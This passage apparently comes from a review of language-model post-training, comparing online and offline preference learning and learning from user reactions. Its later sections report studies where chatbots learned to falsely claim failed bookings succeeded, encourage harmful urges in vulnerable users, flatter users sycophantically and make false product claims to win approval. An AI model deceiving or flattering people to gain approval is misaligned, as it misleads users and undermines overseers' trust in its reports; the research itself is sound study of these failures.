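A model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers, so less variety isn't always harmful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore calls a collapse in variety harmful only if the model uses fewer distinct successful methods and also either solves fewer problems over many attempts or copes less well with unfamiliar ones. More randomness isn't always better either. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that several methods greatly increased randomness without a matching gain in reasoning.

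The fall in Pass@256 that Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured happened during reinforcement learning, so imitation can't account for it. Imitation can still cause the larger loss. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original model's variety of meaning in one version and 38% in another, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to the original model left 93% of it, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

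However, the original model had also learned by imitation, from trillions of tokens of text. The version that lost 62% had copied the worked solutions of just two other models. The larger loss therefore seems to come from imitating a narrow set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can then preserve or worsen the imbalance it starts with.

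## Whether stored preferences can replace new trials

Training changes what a policy produces, so stored comparisons go out of date as the policy learns from them. The parcel shop's stored votes show how customers rank the replies that staff used to send, so they become less relevant once the software starts writing its own. Supporters of the third view therefore want people to judge the policy's current outputs throughout training.

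### The case for judging current outputs

New judgements can correct mistakes that training creates. A policy trained on an imperfect reward model drifts towards replies that the reward model overrates, many of which are missing from the stored data. If people judge these replies, the next version of the reward model can score them properly. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) adds that offline training wastes expensive human feedback, because the learner does not influence which responses people judge.

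*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) expresses the hope that a model might go beyond what people can do if it keeps proposing new responses and learning from people's verdicts. It reasons that people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. Neither cloning nor an archive of ordinary replies offers an obvious way to surpass people.

There is also evidence that new labels improve a model more than the same number of stored ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a reward model and a language model together as new choices between responses came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match offline training on a billion. Their method also estimates where the reward model is uncertain and uses those estimates to guide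 exploration, so fresh outputs alone don't explain the tenfold reduction in labels. Simpler online methods explore only through the policy's own randomness, as *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out, so people rarely judge responses that the policy is unlikely to generate.

The main objection to new trials is the resources they require. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) lists frequent human feedback, real-time model updates and continuous deployment, and explores combining new trials with stored preferences to reduce all three.

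### New votes, new samples and stored pairs

Much "online" training collects no new human judgements, because an existing reward model scores the new responses. The lack of new judgements matters most when the reward model is wrong.

Suppose the shop's reference model offers a postage refund 1% of the time, although the staff never did. The reward model predicts that refunds would satisfy 95% of customers, but the true figure is 30%.

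| Training | Effect on refunds |
|---|---|
| Stored pairs only, with DPO | No comparison mentions refunds, so the loss doesn't directly control how often the model offers them |
| New replies, old reward model | The reward model scores every refund offer at 0.95, and KL-control with $c = 0.2$ raises their share to about 8% |
| New replies, new votes | The next 1,000 replies include about 75 refund offers, most customers dislike them, and the corrected reward cuts their share to 0.3% |

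Only the last method reveals the mistake. However, a reward model can also add new evidence if its makers trained it on people's votes that aren't in the shop's archive. Training then benefits from those votes, even though nobody votes while it runs.

### What new samples add

Tajwar and colleagues studied what happens when an old reward model scores new samples. They separated the effects of two independent design choices, sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad responses.

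| Method | Samples from current policy | Pushes down bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | No | No |
| DPO and IPO on stored pairs | No | Yes |
| Repeatedly imitating the policy's own best samples | Yes | No |
| PPO, or DPO on newly scored pairs | Yes | Yes |

The simplest test used ten-token responses, a vocabulary of 100 tokens and an exactly known reward. The best responses were either ones the reference policy rarely produced or close to those it produced most often. For a fixed amount of data, small batches drawn frequently from the latest policy worked better than large batches that went stale during training. Stale data did much less harm when the best responses were already common.

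Tajwar and colleagues next trained language models to write responses of a particular length. When the reward favoured the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, fresh samples helped. They made almost no difference when the reward favoured responses close to the dataset's average length. In a third version, the researchers again rewarded short responses but truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's writing. Fresh samples then had a larger advantage.

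They found the same advantage in a full-scale test, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions. A separate "gold" reward model, rather than people, labeled the training pairs and evaluated the results.

Lowering the probability of bad responses helped even without new samples. With stored data, DPO shortened responses much more effectively than fine-tuning on the preferred responses did, and it gave larger improvements on two full-scale instruction datasets. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones, so the gap between the two probabilities hardly grew.

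The full-scale tests also help explain when DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. It did so with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose pairs came from a single model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and more distinct pairs, such as a GPT-4 response against a GPT-3.5 one, DPO made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The two effects add up. In the simplest test and the length tests, the researchers had the current policy write several responses, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. When the best responses were rare, this method did better than using stored pairs or imitating the policy's best samples. In the length tests, it also did better than PPO.

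Supervised training was enough when the best responses were already common and the data covered them. In each of the two parcel shops, for example, the best possible result is to satisfy 90% of customers. Fine-tuning on the winners of the votes would satisfy 58% in the first shop, where the best reply makes up only 10% of the archive, and 82% in the second, where the stock apology is both the best reply and the most common.

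Tajwar and colleagues attribute their results to the difference between forward KL, which imitation minimises, and reverse KL, which on-policy reinforcement learning minimises. They prove that minimising reverse KL can shift probability faster than minimising forward KL, for instance between two responses that start out equally likely but have different ideal probabilities.

That advantage is not universal. For a learner with probabilities $p$ and an ideal policy $q$, one small training step changes the score of response $i$ in proportion to

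$$\text{forward: } q_i - p_i \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

Suppose the shop starts with the staff's mix and aims for the KL-control mix of 11% apologies, 26% requests and 63% offers to trace. Forward KL initially raises the offer's score relative to the apology's at a rate of 1.02, compared with 0.75 for reverse KL. The reverse update is slower here because it multiplies the offer's adjustment by its current probability of 10%. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why on-policy methods did best when good responses were rare.

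Fresh samples can also be reused to some extent. PPO did about as well with eight training steps per batch as with one, because it ignores samples that have become too unlikely under the current policy. Repeatedly imitating the best samples worked better with two steps per batch than with one, but results got worse with many more. These experiments didn't vary the quality of the reward model, which matters a great deal when a policy keeps learning from the model's scores.

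### Why sampling can help without adding information

The benefit of fresh samples is puzzling, because scoring them with an old reward model adds no information about what people want. The reward model learned only from the stored votes, and the policy could have learned from those votes directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) relates this to the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about its source.

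They prove that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, where the policy and the reward model can represent the same preferences and training finds the best solution at each stage. In the parcel shop, a reward model fitted to the votes would give the replies the same relative strengths as DPO does. KL-control with the same penalty would then produce the same mix of replies, however many new replies the reward model scored.

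In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training when they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Both versions used DPO, with the same starting model and settings. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post. A reward model fitted to the original votes ranked them, and training used the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the votes. A round of online training also improved a model that had already completed offline DPO.

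Their explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than writing. In their example of a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction to find a good route.

A language model faces a similar problem because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the shop's apology and its offer to trace both begin with "We". A reward model can wait for the whole reply, but the policy must decide how likely "We" should be before the rest exists. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a complete reply and the policy also gets credit for variety, the value of choosing token $a$ after text $s$ is

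$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ that continues } (s,a)} e^{r(y)}$$

Even a simple $r$ can therefore produce a complicated $Q$. DPO fits the policy's token probabilities directly, so it has to learn the complicated function from the votes. The longer route first learns a simple reward, then uses sampling to find a policy that does well under it. The samples add computation, and the simple reward narrows the set of policies that training has to consider.

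Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Reward models that scored whole summaries also predicted unseen votes more accurately than models that added up token scores, even though both kinds started from the same language model and used the same data.

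Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, which suggests that the gap didn't arise because extra samples made training easier. Online training still helped when all the original comparisons came from a single policy, so the gap probably isn't due only to reward models benefiting more than policies from varied data. Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a difference in that penalty couldn't explain the gap. They accept that these factors may contribute, but argue that none is sufficient.

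Their explanation predicts that the online advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. When they tested this with two-word summaries, which take little planning, online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human-written summary in the same order. Judging well on that measure would require the human summary, and copying it would then be enough to score well. Online training gave no improvement, while another pass over the stored pairs gave a slight one.

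The explanation predicts both results, but they have other possible causes. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the stored pairs probably cover the good ones better. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that hasn't memorised the human summaries will score new samples inaccurately, which would make online training ineffective even if the explanation were wrong. The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough votes. Swamy and colleagues didn't observe this, and suggest that their dataset was far too small.

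### How many votes offline learning needs

New votes do add information, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate how much they can save. They assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the aim is to learn the KL-control optimum. Their coverage number, $C$, which is related to the concentrability coefficient $C^*$, compares how much response features vary under the ideal policy and under the policy that supplies the data. It is larger when coverage is worse. For a given pair of policies, it can't exceed the largest ratio of the ideal policy's probability to the data policy's probability for the same response. If the ideal policy offers to trace 63% of the time and the staff do so 10% of the time, that ratio is 6.3.

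Let $R$ limit how far the ideal policy's parameters can be from the starting policy's, and take $C$ at its worst within that distance. If $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the learned parameters, the numbers of votes needed, ignoring constants and less important factors, are

$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: about } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

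The offline figure is a lower bound for the hardest tasks, and it applies to every method that uses only votes on pairs sampled from the starting policy. If another model generated the pairs, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's. The table uses $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 10$.

| Permitted error | Offline votes | On-policy votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

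Both approaches need roughly $C$ votes before they can learn much, because good responses are rare in the first batch. After that, the on-policy learner generates better responses, so its next batch of votes is more informative. The offline learner keeps drawing from the original distribution, where poor coverage multiplies the number of votes it needs for every further gain in accuracy.

Now suppose that customers do like postage refunds, with 95% satisfied, and that the reference model offers them 1% of the time. About 20 of the first 1,000 pairs of replies the shop samples will include a refund. If the votes on those pairs are enough to estimate the reward correctly, KL-control with $c = 0.2$ raises the share of refunds to 8%. About 145 of the next 1,000 pairs will then include one, so the same number of votes provides seven times as much evidence about refunds.

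The KL-control optimum multiplies each reply's reference probability, so a refund offer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however much customers would like it. A starting probability of one in a million is nearly as bad, since the optimum raises it only to about one in 124,000. The shop would do better to have staff write some refund offers and train the model to imitate them before it learns from preferences.

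Kim and colleagues also compared the approaches in experiments that used reward models in place of human judges. In a summarisation task, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
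| Starting model | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

On-policy training needed two rounds to overtake three passes over stored pairs. But it received newly scored pairs in every round, so part of its advantage may come from having more labels. The theorem also doesn't fully apply to these experiments, since it assumes that the judge's votes follow people's true preferences. With an inaccurate reward model, the policy would converge on that model's preferences instead.

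More rounds aren't always better. Some methods penalise distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model, so the changes from each round multiply. In the parcel shop, five such rounds with $c = 1$ have the same effect as one round with $c = 0.2$, and with enough rounds only one reply would remain. In the chat experiment, REBEL, one of these methods, peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

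### A case where offline training did better

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found an advantage for offline over online training. They had EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual language model, write 64 responses to each prompt. A separate reward model, trained only on English preferences, scored them once. The researchers then used DPO on pairs that combined the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. In the online version, EuroLLM-9B wrote 16 new responses per prompt during training, and the same reward model scored them.

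Offline DPO raised the average score on Danish tests by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the gain lasted. With online DPO, the score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value and fluctuated more.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. A reward model has biases, such as giving higher scores to responses with certain superficial features. With online training, the policy produces more of whatever the reward model overrates, receives high scores for it and moves further that way. Scoring the responses once, before training, prevents the policy from finding new errors in the reward model.

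That is a plausible explanation, but the comparison measured test scores and didn't isolate the feedback loop. The online version also picked its examples from fewer samples, so it had weaker ones to learn from. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for the best of 64. The test also covered only one language and one online method, and the researchers call the result "suggestive".

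According to one theoretical argument, online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. That is hard to reconcile with the length tests by Tajwar and colleagues, in which online DPO outperformed online imitation.

The stored responses came from the model being trained, so the result doesn't show that an old archive of other models' responses would work as well. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from aya-3B instead, the average gain across seven languages fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2. They conclude that using the model's own responses matters more than response quality. But aya-3B is smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of source from that of quality, and its responses gave the larger gain in Danish (1.7 points against 1.1).

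### When stored pairs are enough

These findings are compatible, because the value of new trials depends on what the policy can already do, who judges it and how old the data are. Zhao and colleagues describe what a policy can already do as its effective support, meaning the behaviours it produces more often than some small threshold on the tasks of interest. Training can expand that support by making new behaviour reachable, or reshape the policy by changing how often it chooses among behaviours it can already reach.

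They regard preference training on stored pairs as mainly reshaping behavior the model already has. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs often does the same, although strong exploration or guidance can help it add new behavior. Supervised fine-tuning can do either. So if the shop's model never offers a refund, demonstrations can teach it to, but more votes on its current replies would not help. Once the model occasionally offers one, votes can show whether it should do so more often.

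When a model can already produce good responses, what matters most is how often it does. Stored preference pairs, or even cloning the preferred responses, can be enough if good responses are already common. The evidence for on-policy sampling is strongest when good responses are possible but rare, as in the tests of short responses and the theory from Kim and colleagues.

New samples also need to be scored in a way that stays reliable as the policy changes. In the summarisation experiments, a reward model fitted to stored votes was good enough to give a clear benefit. A reward model trained on English preferences may have scored Danish responses less accurately, although Zhang and colleagues found that its scores ranked stored responses well. Unlike new human votes, more samples scored by the same reward model can't correct its errors.

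Stored preference pairs from the model about to be trained are on-policy when training begins and become less so as the model changes. They may remain useful if training is short or keeps the model close to its starting point. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses such pairs to train research agents, for which online trials are expensive. It has a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, scores the attempts with another language model, and pairs the two best with the two worst, giving about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

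Training can also combine new and stored data. Kim and colleagues describe a method that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated in advance to make votes as informative as possible. In their theory, the method removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. The shop could prepare the fixed half before training begins, but customers would still have to judge replies that the software writes after the first round.

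## Whether recorded human reactions show what people want

New votes can correct a faulty reward model only if they are a good guide to what people want. Researchers can pay judges to compare answers carefully, but the makers of a popular chatbot also get far more reactions from its users for free, such as thumbs, hearts, thanks and complaints. These reactions can be a poor guide to what people want for several reasons. Few users react, and those who do aren't typical. They also react to how a reply seems at the time, before they know whether it helped. A policy trained on reactions can also learn to elicit favorable ones without becoming more helpful.

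### Who reacts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press on a reply to attach a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies received one. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye.

Reactions to a small share of a huge number of messages would be plenty of data if the people who reacted were typical. Suppose the parcel shop added a heart button. Out of a thousand customers who are offered a trace, 900 are satisfied, but they go off to follow their parcels and only 1% of them leave a heart, which makes nine hearts. Out of a thousand who get an apology, only 200 are satisfied, but the apology sounds warmer and 10% of them leave a heart, which makes 20. Software trained on these hearts would wrongly rate apologies above offers,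 and more data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

Users also react in words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. More than half of the messages users sent later in a conversation contained feedback, mostly complaints, corrections or rephrased requests. Praise was rare and tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic than average. Users often praised a chatbot for complying with an inappropriate request, and some in LMSYS used praise to encourage it to do something harmful. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so some praise may have been for good answers to demanding questions.

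Liu and colleagues then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on this feedback using KTO, a relative of DPO that needs single replies marked good or bad rather than pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. They had GPT-4o-mini answer either randomly chosen requests or requests that had led to complaints, and in the second case they also gave it the complaint. The table shows the WildChat results on short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, more complex ones (WildBench). Higher scores are better.

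| Training | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Imitation, random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Imitation, using complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Learning from reactions helped Mistral a lot but barely changed Vicuna. Imitating answers to random requests did better in every comparison, although it had the advantage of learning from a stronger model's answers. Using the complaints improved scores on short questions but lowered them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already stated what the user wanted, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may have followed those instructions less closely.

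The feedback was also noisy because a language model had to find it. On hand-labelled conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### Reactions come before outcomes

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this as the difference between foresight and hindsight. If $U(s)$ is the value of outcome $s$, the two kinds of rating are roughly

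$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the user expects after reading the reply and $P$ is what is really likely to happen. Suppose the shop's software tells a customer that the parcel will arrive tomorrow, when the true chance is 30%. If arrival is worth 1 and non-arrival 0, a customer who believes the message rates it 1, but customers who wait until the next day rate it 0.3 on average. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards false confidence.

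Liang and colleagues tested this by training a shopping assistant, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, with DPO on stored comparisons. For one version, the judge saw only the conversation, while for the other it also saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. Language models played both the customers and the judge during training.

The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Ratings range from 1 to 5, and the value of each choice ranges from −1 to 1.

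| What the judge saw in training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Value of choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Conversation and simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the second assistant. Training on immediate ratings had encouraged false claims that products had the features customers wanted. These claims were unusually effective in this setting because customers could learn about the hidden features only by asking the assistant. Simulations with PPO, which generates new replies during training, showed the same pattern, so the problem wasn't specific to stored comparisons.

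People may also prefer replies that do them no good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint, which covered two of the experiments, reported that participants still rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

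Ratings from a deployed assistant fit this pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. A language model flagged conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, or in which Claude made moral judgements or personal decisions for the user. In ordinary use, the most common kind of severe case occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But the flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

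Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on such advice or adopted its moral judgements, often with regret. When users had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, possibly because they hadn't realised it was false. These are correlations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply.

### Training a chatbot to win approval

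If a policy can mislead the people who judge it, new votes may reinforce a reward model's mistakes instead of correcting them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model. In each round, the model held new conversations with the simulated users, who approved or disapproved, and the researchers trained it on the results with KTO.

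In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and some approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

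Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful advice, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the chatbot learned to discourage bookings more subtly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the changes.

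The researchers chose tasks where they expected problems and instructed language models to play the users. The experiments therefore show what training can do if some users react this way, but not how many real users do.

### Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues trained on reactions from real users and tested the results on real users. They first had to choose which reactions to use as a signal. Earlier work had tried several. Jaques and colleagues compared votes with sentiment. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) considered whether the user replied, how long the reply was and how positive it sounded, and called these "coarse proxy" measures of quality.

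Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They checked which first-day reactions predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as how many messages the person sent on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Someone who already enjoys chatbots may both leave hearts and return, so these results don't show that hearts make people stay.

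Next, they trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. The training data contained a million replies with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and the researchers raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough examples to learn from. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, which users seldom give hearts.

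A heart applies to a single reply, so the data contained no direct comparisons. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took an existing set of paired comparisons and discarded one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining half was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two replies people preferred.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using the heart predictor and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weights for helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

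| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and the smaller increase's is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are calculated as if every message were independent, but one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

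The extra hearts may mean little for long-term satisfaction. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and did so at the rate in the earlier analysis, 280 more hearts per million replies would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

The researchers found that the chatbot had become more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, so the chatbot had learned a real pattern but applied it in the wrong place. Jaques and colleagues' chatbot made a similar mistake when it earned its question reward by asking a question in every reply.

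However, if farewells kept that advantage, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would explain only about two points of the 28% rise. Most of the rest probably came from the change in tone, which is harder to judge because a friendlier chatbot may be a real improvement for someone who wants company.

The heart predictor forecast live results well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But this doesn't show that hearts measured benefit.

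### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

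OpenAI trains its chat models by supervised fine-tuning on what it considers ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and included more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

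When Meta added a heart reward with a weight of 0.3, helpfulness's share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54%, although the helpfulness weight itself stayed the same.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company gave that result more weight. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

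Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

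The case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, because OpenAI made several changes at once and gave no measurements of sycophancy with and without the new signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The case is better evidence about testing, because a user trial favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

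### How supporters respond

Supporters of learning from users point out that the alternatives have biases too. Han and colleagues argue that paid judges who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on a fixed dataset of real conversations, including users' own comments and earlier chats, clearly improved on strong alternatives for individual users. It predicts major further gains if a deployed model keeps learning from new conversations.

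Combining reactions with other signals can limit the harm. When Meta gave hearts a lower weight, hearts rose modestly, helpfulness fell slightly and no repetitive farewells appeared. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is helpful enough, so that extra charm can't compensate for a worse answer.

A reward model trained on broader data may also avoid some of the bias in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make this behaviour much more or less common. This result is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but the reward model still didn't correct the problem.

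Developers can also wait for longer-term outcomes. The simplest measure is whether users return, but Han and colleagues caution that such outcomes are much harder to predict from a single reply. People may also return because they have become dependent on a chatbot. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating outcomes. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making the customer more optimistic. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many steps.

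A third safeguard, KL-control, limits how far the model drifts from the reference model. It is much weaker against habits the model already has than against gibberish. Increasing the share of replies that contain "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% can add as little as about 0.017 nats of KL divergence per reply. Meta's training included a KL penalty, but farewells still became more common. A stricter penalty would have reduced them, but it would also have limited useful changes.

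### What demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations have a corresponding weakness, since a clone of the parcel shop's staff copies all 60 stock apologies whether or not they worked. Selecting replies by customers' reactions can improve on this, even if the reactions are unreliable. Suppose 60% of satisfied customers thank the shop, and 30% of dissatisfied ones do so out of politeness. Nearly half of the thanked replies are then failures, but cloning only the thanked replies would still raise satisfaction from 36% to 40%. Cloning only the replies that really satisfied customers would raise it to 50%. If satisfied and dissatisfied customers thanked the shop equally often, selecting the thanked replies would not raise satisfaction.

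*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this kind of selection. Small language models attempted tasks for simulated users each day, and each night they trained mainly by imitating the attempts that seemed successful. In an online shop, a model that learned from attempts whose actual outcomes were good improved from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week. For other models, a separate program judged success from the customer's reaction. In three of five runs, this program wrongly counted polite thanks as success on the first night. The models in those runs each imitated one to three failed attempts, stopped buying anything and never recovered.

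A later version of the program first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned attempts for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five models then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp could not explain the decline, though these models had few examples to learn from because clear approval was rare.

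Interpreting reactions more accurately could not help when customers didn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the company's database and often sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it had failed to make. As a result, 80% of the conversations selected for imitation were failures. The larger of two models completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

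The same model fell to 13% even when it imitated only true successes, most of which involved airline bookings, so reactions were not the only cause. With three runs of each kind, the overall difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the airline tasks, where the model finished at 35% after learning from true successes and 2% after learning from customers' thanks.
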